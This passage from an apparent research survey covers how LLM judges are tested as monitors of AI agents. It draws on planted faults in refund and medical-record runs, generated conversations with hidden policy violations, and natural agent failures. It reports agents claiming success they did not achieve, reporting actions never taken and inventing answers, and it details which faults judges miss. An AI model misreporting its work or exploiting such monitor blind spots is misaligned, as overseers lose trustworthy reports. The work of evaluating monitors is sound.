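The 14B step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, so its paired discrimination was 1.00 on each of the four types. The same small model scored zero when it was given only the reply. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the top of the 95% confidence interval). If 5% of runs had faults, a false-alarm rate that high would make about 40% of the judge's flags wrong.

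Some of these faults were easier to detect than they should have been. The script's reply states the authorised refund, and the planted fault doesn't change that sentence. So in 75 runs the agent pays out the full order total but tells the customer a lower figure, which gave the step judge a second clue. A real agent would be more consistent. When Mohammadi later used a model instead of the script, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had actually paid. The result doesn't depend on the extra clue, because the judge also flagged the other 125 runs, which didn't contain it.

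The judge did far worse on faults in the reply itself. Each invented promise was one of four sentences: a replacement was on its way, the agent had cancelled a linked subscription, the account had a €10 voucher as an apology, or a courier would collect the item the next morning. Nothing in the runs supported any of them. The judge flagged the voucher all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs.

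The judge had all the evidence it needed to catch the error, since it received every tool result and the procedure in its prompt required the agent to assert only what the results supported. On one run that ended with the cancelled subscription, it worked through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. A keyword search of its written reasons for the 41 misses found that the judge mentioned the reply in 39 and mentioned and accepted the false promise in 11. The instruction to check each step seems to have led the judge to check little besides the steps.

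The test used only four sentences, so it can't establish which promises this judge misses or why the voucher was different. The catch rate would have been about 2% without the voucher sentence and 100% with only that sentence. A team that plants promises needs many wordings and should report results for each one as well as the average.

### Separating the evidence from the instruction

The outcome judge and the step judge read different material and follow different instructions. The outcome judge is told to flag a run only if the answer itself gives a reason, while the step judge is told to check every step. Either difference could explain the gap between the judges. Mohammadi therefore published predictions and then tested all four combinations of material and instructions on the 14B model. This test added the 41 clean controls missing from the first round, so that each of the 300 faults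 had a matching clean control.

| The judge reads | Its task | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, reply changed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

When the judge cannot see the steps, the instruction makes no difference to how often it detects faults that leave the reply unchanged, as the proof requires. (The −0.01 comes from one of the 200 pairs, where the software gave different verdicts on identical text.) The judge detects most of these faults when it can see the steps, even if it is asked to judge only the reply.

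The instruction accounts for the remaining 0.31, nearly all of it from two faults. When asked to judge the reply, the model flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the check or ignored the fee, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. This makes some sense, because neither of those two faults harmed the customer. A team that adds the tool record to its judge's input but leaves the old question in the prompt may therefore miss more errors than it expects, mainly procedural slips.

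Invented promises stayed hard to detect in every combination. The model scored 0.26 on them when it read every step and judged the reply, and 0.18 when it checked each step, but this difference could be due to chance. A larger model or a separate check of the reply might do better, but *trajectory-judge* didn't test either.

### The same test on medical records

Results from two small models at one imaginary refund desk are a narrow basis for general claims. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, repeated the design in a simulated medical records system, where agents look up laboratory results and order drugs, tests and referrals. The judges were six open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters.

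Ghafouri also changed the source of the clean runs. Of the 193 clean controls, 137 were genuine agent runs that had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter program that checks each step. The other 56 came from scripts and were mostly for drug orders. From these clean runs, Ghafouri made 416 faulty runs with eight types of error, including the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory check, a misreported value, and an order reported but never placed. When an edit changed a value mentioned in the final answer, Ghafouri updated the answer too, which avoids the inconsistent refund amounts in Mohammadi's set. Another 60 runs contained harmless edits, such as fields in a different order, which the judges barely reacted to.

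These are the averages over the six judges when their task was to check each step.

| The judge reads | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the tool results | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Zero detections were inevitable for unchanged answers, because a judge that sees only the reply can't detect an error that doesn't affect it. The zero for changed answers is more worrying. If an agent misreports a laboratory value, the answer does change, but a judge with nothing to compare it with has no reason to prefer the right number to the wrong one.

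The tool results mattered more than the refund desk might suggest, since the step judge there received calls and results together. With only the calls, the judges still flagged 39% of the correct runs. Adding the results reduced that to 7% and improved discrimination. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made the judges worse at catching misreported values, by 0.18. A fluent explanation may make a wrong number seem more credible, but the experiment didn't test that.

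Even when the judge could see everything, misreported values were the hardest errors to detect, with a discrimination of 0.45. Discrimination was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes. The judge in the refund-desk study was also weakest where it had to compare the agent's closing statement with the record. The two studies used different models and different kinds of false statement, so testers should expect this weakness in other judges and check for it.

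In Ghafouri's tests, an 8B model, Qwen3 8B, reached a discrimination of 0.67 with a false-alarm rate of 13%, so Mohammadi's 8B judge at the refund desk probably failed because of that particular model and prompt rather than its size. Specialized training doesn't guarantee a better judge. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B tuned for medicine, did worse than the general model. It passed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge passed any.

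The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, because it only compares orders and answers with the expected ones. The judges flagged 95% of those runs. Catching faults that such a grader can't detect is the best reason to use a judge.

### Larger models and looser edits

The language models that judged the refund desk and the medical records are all open models, and none is close to the frontier. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges as strong as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The runs came from agents that research a question on the web and write a report. A language model planted a fault in one step of a run or one passage of a report, and two annotators confirmed that the fault was there. The judge then scored the original and edited versions separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score.

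GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate on reasoning faults, at 46%. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest rates on tool-use faults (55%) and report faults (48%), but reached only 26% on reasoning faults. GPT-5.4 reached 51% on tool use and 37% on reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 53% on tool use and 19% on reasoning.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 14B model's perfect score, so they don't show that frontier judges are worse. A tie counts as a failure in this test, so a judge that gives both versions four out of five gets no credit, and chance performance isn't 50%. Many of the edits, such as a shallow reflection or a missing piece of evidence, also weaken a run without making it fail. The refund desk has a written procedure that defines what counts as a fault, whereas a research task has no single correct path. Wang and colleagues required only that the original be free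 of the planted fault at the place of the edit, so both versions may contain other flaws that bring their scores closer together.

They also didn't rerun the tools. Their rule was to leave the surrounding steps and their results untouched, which keeps the edit small but means that a later step can rely on something the edited step would never have produced. Rerunning a live web search would have changed far more than one step, so this was probably the best compromise, but it makes the label less clean than at a desk where a small database holds the entire environment.

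Run length seems to cause much of the difficulty. When GPT-5.4 scored only the relevant step instead of the full trajectory, its success rate on reasoning faults rose from 37% to 56%. The refund desk's six-step run is therefore a relatively easy test, and a team whose agents take fifty steps should plant its errors in runs of that length.

### Planted errors and an agent's own

Mohammadi planted 50 faults of each type in the refund desk runs. To see which faults occur without planting, Mohammadi gave Qwen2.5-14B the procedure and had it handle 60 cases. The rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs. All 13 were early stops, mostly in cases where the shop had already refunded the order. The true count could be higher, because the rules can't detect a wrong tool or an invented promise.

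The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13 runs, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent the customer an answer that sounded like a resolution. The planted early stops all end with a promise to get back to the customer, which is a clear sign that the job isn't finished. The exact rates mean little, because there were only 13 runs and the same model drove the agent and judged it. But although the planted and natural faults were both called early stops, they differed in the feature that made the natural ones hard to detect.

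Scripted clean runs have a similar weakness. The eight rules missed every wrong-tool fault, so Mohammadi tried an extra rule that requires the exact order of steps in the script. It caught all 50 of those faults and raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. On the agent's own runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the original rules had passed, often because the agent had escalated twice or without an eligibility check. Some of those may be real lapses. But the clean runs all follow one script, so the absence of false alarms on them is little evidence of how the rule performs on runs that don't follow it. The same is true of the step judge's perfect record on the scripted runs.

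The results from the medical records are more encouraging. Ghafouri ran the step-checking program on all 1,260 unedited agent runs, and a quarter of them broke at least one rule. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and actions that the agent reported but did not submit, all of which resemble errors that Ghafouri had planted.

Software testing researchers have studied this question on a much larger scale. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compares 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs with 230,000 artificial ones. For each real bug, the researchers took the test that exposed it and checked whether adding that test to the suite also exposed artificial bugs. It did for 73% of the real bugs. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger types of artificial bug,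 and the remaining 17% had no artificial counterpart. Test suites that caught more artificial bugs also tended to catch more real ones, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the program each suite covered.

Those percentages don't transfer to conversations, but the middle group suggests a way to improve a test set. When a planted error is easier to catch than the agent's own version, the tester can write a new edit that copies the agent's version. At the refund desk, the agent in the new edit would stop early and, in its last message, tell the customer politely and specifically that the shop has dealt with the refund.

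## Generating whole conversations around a hidden flaw

Error injection keeps the clean control almost identical to the faulty run, but it limits what the faulty run can contain. If a tester edits the agent's third message, the customer's next message still responds to the original version. Some failures also require changing more than one value, such as when an agent evades a question for a whole paragraph.

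A second way to build hard negatives is to choose the flaw first and have a language model write the entire conversation around it. The customer's replies then respond to the faulty message, and the reference label comes from the instructions given to the model. The label is correct only if the model followed those instructions. The model may leave the flaw out, write a different one or add another by accident, so these tests need a lot of checking and filtering, and the filters affect what a judge's score means.

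Earlier tests took a similar approach with single answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) collected 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, each with one correct and one subtly wrong answer by the same model. With the same prompt, GPT-4o picked the correct answer for 57% of pairs and o3-mini, which reasons at length first, for 81%. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, 2,000 pairs of answers to judge against a supplied document. The best model, o1, chose correctly in both presentation orders for 55% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Two tests from 2026 extend the idea to conversations of several turns.

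### An agent with altered rules

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice when a contact-centre agent breaks its employer's rules. It starts with rules from real companies and adds more written by a language model. Some rules apply throughout a call, such as showing empathy. Others are steps in a workflow, such as booking a flight, or apply only under a condition, such as transferring callers at once if they ask for a human.

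The test gives the judge the original rules and the agent a copy with some rules altered. Nobody has to tell the agent to make mistakes, because it breaks the original rules by following its own copy.

In an invented example, Maya's restaurant requires its agent to read back the date, time and party size before booking. The altered copy of this rule omits the date. The agent then sounds careful, and only someone who knows the original rule would notice that it never checked the date.

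An alteration must change something visible in the text, and it must be incompatible with the original. Changing "at most three options" to "only two options" fails the second condition, because an agent that offers two options still obeys the original rule.

Many such alterations would be easy to spot, so Yang and colleagues search for ones that aren't:

1. A model writes several altered versions of a rule.
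2. For each version, a model rewrites the agent's reply at a point in an existing conversation where the rule applies.
3. One judge compares the old and new replies and decides whether the agent's behaviour has changed, ignoring differences in wording.
4. A second judge reads the new conversation with the original rule and decides whether the reply breaks it.
5. The search keeps a version only if the first judge confirms a change and the second judge sees no violation. If no version qualifies, a model revises them using both judges' comments, for up to three rounds.

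Choosing test cases by what a model gets wrong is known as adversarial filtering.

To produce the final conversations, the researchers replaced 30% of the steps in a workflow with altered versions and, half of the time, also replaced one conditional rule. One model played the caller and steered the conversation towards situations where the altered rules would apply. A second model picked the rule for each turn, and a third wrote the agent's reply. If the chosen rule was altered, the turn's label was "violation". Further judges checked that each reply followed the agent's copy of the rules, and the agent rewrote any that didn't.

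The result was 318 conversations about airlines, healthcare and insurance, averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each. Because every alteration had to be visible in the text, the set covers policy violations such as skipped checks. It contains no errors like the wrong date in Maya's booking, which a judge could catch only by checking the tool record.

### Why a good detector gets most conversations wrong

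For each of the agent's turns, the judge names the rule that governs it and says whether the turn breaks that rule. Yang and colleagues report three measures:

- Strict guideline accuracy covers the compliant turns. The judge has to name the right rule and say that the agent followed it.
- Violation detection accuracy covers the turns that break a rule. The judge has to flag the turn but can name any rule. This is recall, counted by turn.
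- Conversation-level accuracy is the share of conversations in which the judge gets both the rule and the verdict right at every turn.

| Judge | Measure | Healthcare | Insurance | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Compliant turns right | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| | Violations flagged | 78% | 84% | 81% |
| | Conversations wholly right | 28% | 30% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Compliant turns right | 92% | 92% | 88% |
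| | Violations flagged | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| | Conversations wholly right | 57% | 51% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Compliant turns right | 87% | 89% | 89% |
| | Violations flagged | 89% | 87% | 89% |
| | Conversations wholly right | 46% | 39% | 51% |

GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the violations but got only 28% to 47% of the conversations wholly right. Most of that gap arises because a conversation counts as wholly right only if GPT-5 judges every reply correctly. In a hypothetical healthcare conversation with six compliant replies from the agent and three violations, GPT-5 would be right on 93% of compliant replies and 78% of violations. If its errors were independent, it would get all nine right with a probability of 0.93⁶ × 0.78³, or about 31%, which is close to the 28% it achieved. Even a judge that was right on 98% of replies would make at least one error in about one in six such conversations.

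GPT-5 may therefore still flag most faulty conversations, despite the low figure. Suppose a team only wants to know whether a conversation contains any violation. GPT-5 would flag a single violation with a probability of 78%. With three violations and independent errors, it would flag at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.22³, or 99%. The same judge could score 28%, 78% or 99%, depending on the question and on how many faults each conversation contains.

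False alarms add up over a conversation in the same way. The table gives only an upper limit on their rate, because a judge also loses credit when it correctly passes a turn but names the wrong rule. For GPT-5 in healthcare, that limit is 7% of compliant turns. At that rate, a judge would wrongly flag at least one turn in more than a third of conversations with six correct replies. The set lacks the matched correct conversations needed to measure the actual rate.

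Both models date from 2025, so newer judges may do better, but the arithmetic applies to them too.

### Which errors GPT-5 made

Yang and colleagues sorted 464 of GPT-5's errors by hand. The most common was applying the wrong rule, which accounted for 57% of errors on compliant turns and 70% of errors on violations.

On a compliant turn, this error is often harmless. In one example, the agent transfers a caller to a human and then says a polite goodbye. GPT-5 correctly reported no violation, but it matched the goodbye to the rule on transfers instead of the rule on ending calls. When the turn does contain a violation, the same error makes the judge miss it. The faulty reply resembles a different step of the workflow, so the judge checks it against that step and passes it. A judge with a long policy document has to find the right rule before applying it, and GPT-5 had more trouble finding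 the rule than applying it.

In the other errors, GPT-5 was too strict with compliant turns or too lenient with violations. For example, when a caller asked to cancel a policy "effective today", the agent recorded that day's date, as the rule required, but GPT-5 called the date arbitrary. In 41 of 256 errors, it accepted a violation because the behaviour resembled what the rule required, and in another 33 it overlooked key evidence of a violation, such as a missing request for a document.

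Reasonable people could disagree about some of these verdicts. One rule requires the agent to transfer callers to "a human agent or claims workflow" if they report a damaged wheelchair and want compensation. The agent took down the claim itself. GPT-5 accepted this as a claims workflow, but according to the reference label, the agent should have transferred the caller.

Another label is disputed because an early flaw affected the rest of a generated conversation. Under an altered rule, the agent told a caller that all links would come through the current call channel. Later it offered to send an upload link to "this call channel", although the rule for that step says to use the channel the caller selected. GPT-5 flagged the later reply, which is labeled compliant because the earlier change had already set the channel. But GPT-5 had only the original rules, under which the caller should have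 had a choice. At least some of its apparent strictness therefore depends on how the test labels replies that follow from an earlier mistake.

The last judge in the table is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Yang and colleagues trained on 1,400 examples from their airline conversations, with reasoning written by GPT-5. Before training, it flagged 26% to 32% of violations and judged at most 2% of conversations entirely correctly. After training, it beat GPT-5 on both measures in all three domains, including the two absent from its training data. This shows that the model's small size wasn't the main obstacle. But the training and test conversations came from the same process, so the model may also have learned what that process's violations look like. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how much fine-tuning would help on real calls.

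### Matched conversations with one flaw

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document. The documents are machine-learning papers, biomedical research and companies' annual reports. One conversation in each pair contains a single flaw, confined to one turn, and the other should contain none. The judge reads the document and both conversations.

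The flaw is one of seven: the assistant contradicts itself, evades the question, buries the answer in a disorganised reply, invents an answer that the document doesn't support, forgets an earlier instruction, guesses instead of asking what an ambiguous question means, or refuses a question that the document answers. As in *CompliBench*, none of the flaws involves a tool call.

A model writes the two conversations separately, so the judge can't find the flaw just by looking for the one difference between them. Each good conversation contains the situation where the flaw could arise. For instance, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the good conversation also asks something the document can't answer, and the assistant says so. Otherwise a judge could learn to suspect any conversation with an unanswerable question.

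Because the two conversations are written separately, they differ in many ways, and a judge can pick the better one for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Tang and colleagues therefore give credit only for joint correctness, which requires the judge to identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. With two conversations, three turns and seven types of flaw, a judge guessing at random would succeed once in 42 attempts on average.

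Xu and colleagues had already found that judges can give the right answer for the wrong reason. They asked GPT-4o to check whether six judges' explanations used the intended criterion. When they counted an answer as correct only if its explanation did so, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

Joint correctness can also understate what a judge detects. In one pair, the assistant explains most of a paper's method correctly but says it can't tell whether training adjusts certain variables, although the paper states that it doesn't. GPT-OSS-20B picked the right conversation and the right turn but called the flaw evasion instead of unnecessary refusal, so it got no credit. A team that only needs to know which conversation is flawed would count this as a correct detection. The weaker judges label many different flaws as evasion, so the requirement to name the type lowers their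 scores most. When Tang and colleagues dropped that requirement, though, the ranking of the judges barely changed, with a correlation of 0.97 between the old and new rankings.

GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and also verified them in three stages:

- Coherence: before any dialogue exists, does the plan for each conversation make sense? A user who asks only precise questions, for example, gives the assistant no ambiguity to ignore.
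- Adherence: does the flaw appear in the planned turn and nowhere else, and does the other conversation handle the situation properly?
- Grounding: does the document support every factual claim outside the flawed turn?

The verifier is given the flaw's intended location, so its task is easier than the judge's. Of 1,200 pairs, 1,194 passed the first stage, 1,031 the second and 821 the third. Later filters, based on how judges and people responded to the pairs, reduced the set to 652, or 54% of the original.

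Disorganisation was the hardest flaw to write, and 130 of 174 such pairs failed the adherence check. A slightly muddled reply has no real flaw, but the model tends to lose or distort a fact when it muddles the reply further, which introduces a different flaw.

### Rating judges and pairs on one scale

Tang and colleagues ran 21 judges on the pairs and analysed the results with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from their wins and losses. Here each judge plays against each pair. The judge wins if it is jointly correct, and otherwise the pair wins. The model gives every judge *j* and every pair *q* a positive strength *θ* and assumes that

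probability that the judge is right = *θ*ⱼ ÷ (*θ*ⱼ + *θ*_q).

The researchers then convert the strengths to the Elo scale familiar from chess, so that the probability depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

probability that the judge is right = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) ÷ 400)).

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a rating of 1959. Pairs in which the assistant should have asked for clarification have a median rating of 1525, the highest of any flaw. The probability that Gemini judges a pair rated 1525 correctly is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1525 − 1959) / 400)), or about 92%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the lowest-rated judge at 762, the same formula gives about 1%.

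GPT-5.5 came second at 1867, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 1724. Strong models don't always judge well. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, came eleventh at 1510, below several open models.

A rating near the top also doesn't guarantee success on a given pair. On one pair about Monsanto's annual report, 13 of the 21 judges were jointly correct. GPT-5.5 chose the wrong conversation, while GPT-OSS-20B got all three parts right.

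The ratings are useful for comparing judges, but they measure performance relative to this group of judges and pairs. A tester can't convert Gemini's rating of 1959 into the share of faulty conversations it would flag in practice. The paired format also reveals that one of the two conversations is flawed, so the judge never has to decide whether to flag anything.

To get closer to ordinary use, Tang and colleagues had the judges score each conversation on its own, from 1 to 10, in a sample of 100 pairs. The ranking of the judges was broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.81. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than four points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the weakest three judges, the difference was less than one point, which would make it hard to set a useful threshold. A team that monitors live traffic should give this version of the test more weight, despite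 its smaller sample.

### When the writing model is also a judge

GPT-5.5 came second on the test it wrote. To see whether writing the test had helped it, Tang and colleagues made a smaller set with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order (correlation 0.98), and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The new set had only 107 usable pairs, but two large moves in the expected directions are unlikely to be due to chance.

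Tan and colleagues found a bias in the other direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64% of the pairs that GPT-4o had written, but on only 45% of those it had written itself. No other model they tested lost more than about seven points between the two sets.

The source of the errors probably explains the difference. The wrong answers in *JudgeBench* are real attempts to answer correctly, so a model that makes a mistake when answering may well accept the same mistake when judging. In *RankJudge*, a model deliberately writes the flaw from a definition that also appears in the judge's instructions. A judge may then detect evasion because the reply matches how the judge itself would interpret that definition.

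A team that compares judges should therefore use a model that isn't being compared to write the conversations. If every strong model is a candidate, the team can have two different models each write a set and see how much the results differ. This bias matters in practice when a company uses the same model as its agent and its judge. The model could look like a good judge on conversations it flawed on purpose, even if it overlooks the mistakes it makes as an agent on real calls.

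### Cases that are hard by construction

A judge's recall on filtered cases depends on both the judge and the filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect on four language-understanding tests with 18 models of the time. Their algorithm trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the examples, removed the examples the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process.

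In one of the tests, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest model, none of them scored above 45%, while guessing would give about 33%.

The filter also changed how the models ranked. It lowered scores most for whichever model had supplied the representations, and it disproportionately kept examples that human annotators disagreed on.

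A hypothetical case shows why such disputed examples survive filtering. Suppose a model writes 100 altered replies, all labeled "violation", but only 90 break a rule and the other 10 are harmless. The judge used for filtering performs well, flagging 80 of the violations and only one of the harmless replies. The filter keeps the 19 replies that the judge passed, which are ten violations and nine harmless replies. Filtering therefore raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 47%, and the judge's recall drops from 89% on the original violations to zero on those that remain.

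*CompliBench* uses this kind of filter, but also requires each alteration to be incompatible with the original rule. One judge in the filter looks for violations, and the other confirms that the agent's behaviour changed, which isn't necessarily a violation. When a human expert checked 100 cases, the first judge was right in 84. This accuracy doesn't show how many labels are wrong, because the filter keeps cases where that judge missed a violation along with those it correctly passed.

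Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that the share of wrong labels is far below the 47% in the invented case. It flagged 91% to 95% of the labelled violations and got 88% to 92% of the compliant turns right. A judge could hardly do both if almost half of the labelled violations were harmless. The same results show that these violations were hard mainly for the filtering judge, since Gemini 3 Pro found most of them even though it had to search the whole set of rules for the relevant one.

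Recall on a filtered set is therefore not an estimate of recall on real traffic, which still includes the easy failures. Those failures could make real recall higher, but it could also be lower, because deliberately written errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, found evidence of this in school mathematics. They had the same judges grade 224 exam answers by real students and 224 answers to the same problems by models playing students. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' answers but only 12.8% of the models'. The three other judges were also worse on the students' answers. When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, no mark differed from the first by two points or more, so the students' answers weren't simply impossible to grade.

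The comparison only partly applies. Students are people, while the agents that a conversation judge reads are language models like the judge, so their errors may be more familiar to it. But real customers are also people, and most of them don't behave like a simulated caller who steers towards the altered rules. A team can't tell in advance whether the filter or the artificial writing will have the larger effect.

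It can at least measure the first one by running the judge on all the candidate conversations as well as on those that pass the filter. The unfiltered results show how the judge handles the writing model's ordinary errors, and the filtered set helps find the types of error that need attention.

### Label errors and shared blind spots

The conversations that fool the most judges include both the best test cases and the ones with the worst labels, so Tang and colleagues applied three more filters. They dropped pairs on which every judge was right or every judge was wrong, then pairs that human auditors had found ambiguous or mislabelled, and finally the 5% with the highest difficulty ratings. Here are the numbers of pairs for each flaw.

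| Flaw | Written | Verified | Dropped: same result for all judges | Dropped: audit | Dropped: hardest 5% | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 132 | 96 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 88 |
| Evasion | 165 | 126 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 108 |
| Disorganised reply | 174 | 34 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Invented answer | 180 | 156 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| Forgotten instruction | 147 | 86 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 79 |
| No request for clarification | 231 | 178 | 41 | 11 | 23 | 103 |
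| Unnecessary refusal | 171 | 145 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 140 |
| All | 1,200 | 821 | 118 | 17 | 34 | 652 |

The first of these filters makes sense for ranking judges, because a pair on which they all do equally well or badly can't separate them. But for a team deciding whether to trust a judge, a correctly labelled pair that every judge fails is among the most valuable in the set, because it reveals an error that the team won't catch by switching to another judge or asking several to vote.

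Tang and colleagues suspect that pairs that every judge fails are mostly mislabelled, and they have some evidence that hard pairs are less reliable. Their auditors examined 120 of the 703 pairs that remained after the first filter and found problems in 17, mostly among those with the highest ratings. The researchers also trained a small model separately on 100 pairs from each of three difficulty bands. It scored more than twice as high when trained on the easiest band as when trained on the hardest.

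Neither result is conclusive. The auditors could read all 21 judges' verdicts and reasons, and were told to start with pairs that most judges had missed and to skim those where the judges agreed with the label. They were therefore more likely to find faults in hard pairs, even if easy pairs had just as many. The training result could also have occurred if the hard pairs had correct labels but were too difficult for a small model to learn much from.

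The filters most affected one flaw, the failure to ask for clarification. It accounts for 11 of the 17 pairs that the audit removed and 23 of the 34 that the difficulty cut removed. Only 103 of its 178 verified pairs reached the published set. The 41 of its pairs that had the same result for all judges may include some that every judge got wrong, but the published counts don't separate these from pairs that every judge got right. Judges may also have noticed the flaw in some of the 41 and called it evasion.

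Unclear criteria for what counts as an ambiguous question could explain many of these losses. If the audit used a uniform random sample, as the main text says, it would have included about 23 pairs with this flaw, and roughly half of those would have had a problem. An appendix instead describes a sample of pairs already suspected of having problems, in which case the flaw's overall error rate would probably be lower. Either way, the difficulty cut probably removed some valid tests of something that judges do badly. An agent that guesses what a customer means is also a common cause of wrong bookings.

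The hardest cases are better set aside for people to label again. The reviewers need the rules, the document and any tool record, but they shouldn't see the intended label or any judge's verdict until they have recorded their own. The team can then discard the cases that turn out to be wrong or ambiguous and keep the rest as a separately scored set of confirmed misses. Relabeling takes little time because there are few such cases. In *RankJudge*, there would have been at most 152 pairs, a count that includes many easy pairs that every judge got right.

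An automatic filter can remove good test cases such as Maya's call. If a team gave 21 judges only the transcript, all of them would probably miss the flaw and pass the call. A filter that treats a unanimous miss as a sign of a bad label would then delete the call from the test.

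## Testing judges on errors agents make unprompted

Planted and generated errors are only as realistic as the people or models designing them can make them. A tester can avoid this limit by letting an agent work normally and keeping the runs in which it fails, so that nobody chooses the error or decides how well to hide it. Identifying those runs is difficult because the conversation alone often doesn't show whether the agent failed.

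### What GPT-4 missed in 2024

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, an early test of this kind for single answers. It uses answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks that these models often got wrong: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking every part of a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer or rests on a factual error. Experts spent about 90 hours labelling 900 answers, and a second expert verified each label. The team did not use deliberately written mistakes because it considered them unsuitable for testing detection in realistic settings.

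Here is the recall of two leading models of the time, and of human experts, on the errors in GPT-4's answers.

| Task | GPT-4 (January 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a maths problem | 60% | 36% | 82% |
| Checking a claim | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| Deciding whether a question has an answer | 13% | 26% | 86% |

GPT-4 missed about seven in eight of the faulty answers on the last two tasks, but about 90% of the answers it flagged were faulty. Among the 12 models tested, the stronger ones generally had higher precision and lower recall. GPT-4 caught a much larger share of Llama 2's errors, with recall between 55% and 87%. Llama 2's mistakes may have been cruder, or GPT-4 may have overlooked mistakes it tends to make itself. Voting across several answers or models didn't help, and neither did giving the judge written evaluation steps.

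Newer models catch more errors, but they miss omissions more often than contradictions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on flawed reasoning about images. They detected 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. These errors were planted, so the figures can't be compared directly with ReaLMistake's. The weakness on omissions is still relevant to agents, because an agent can confirm a booking it never made.

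### Letting a state check find the failures

Kamoi and colleagues needed experts to find the errors. With agents that change a database, a program can do most of that work:

1. Run the agent on tasks with a known correct final state, in a test copy of the system.
2. Keep the runs that fail the state check.
3. From those, keep the runs whose closing message claims success.
4. Have a person read a sample of the runs kept and the runs discarded, since the state check and the message filter can both be wrong.
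5. Keep successful runs of the same tasks as controls.

These controls are weaker than the clean controls in error injection, because two natural runs of one task differ in more than the fault.

The third step is important because agents rarely crash when they fail. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined 1,485 failed customer-service runs and found that 96.5% had ended normally, while the rest had broken off partway.

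The tester also has to accept whatever errors the agent makes. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs and found that only 66 contained an action that made the goal impossible to achieve. In the others, the agent had stopped while the task was still possible, typically by handing the customer to a human. Their agents were fairly weak open models, so a stronger agent may produce a different mix. But a team that wants to test a judge on wrong dates or refund amounts may have to collect a great many runs or plant those errors itself.

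Testers can get more failures by breaking the agent's tools, and the agent still makes the resulting errors itself. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents met faults such as a locked database or a truncated query result, and between 6% and 26% of those runs ended with a confidently invented answer. The study also shows why labels should come from comparing answers with the truth. Two language models agreed only moderately (kappa 0.58) when they sorted the agents' behaviour into types, but agreement reached 0.91 when the measure compared each answer with the true one.

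The failures used to test a judge should come from the current agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had unchanged judges assess code written by successive agents, with the projects' own tests as the reference. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches when the agent was more capable. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, the rank correlation between capability and wrong acceptance averaged 0.94. If the same holds for conversations, testing a judge on failures from last year's agent will overstate how well it detects failures from this year's agent.

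### 616 false successes

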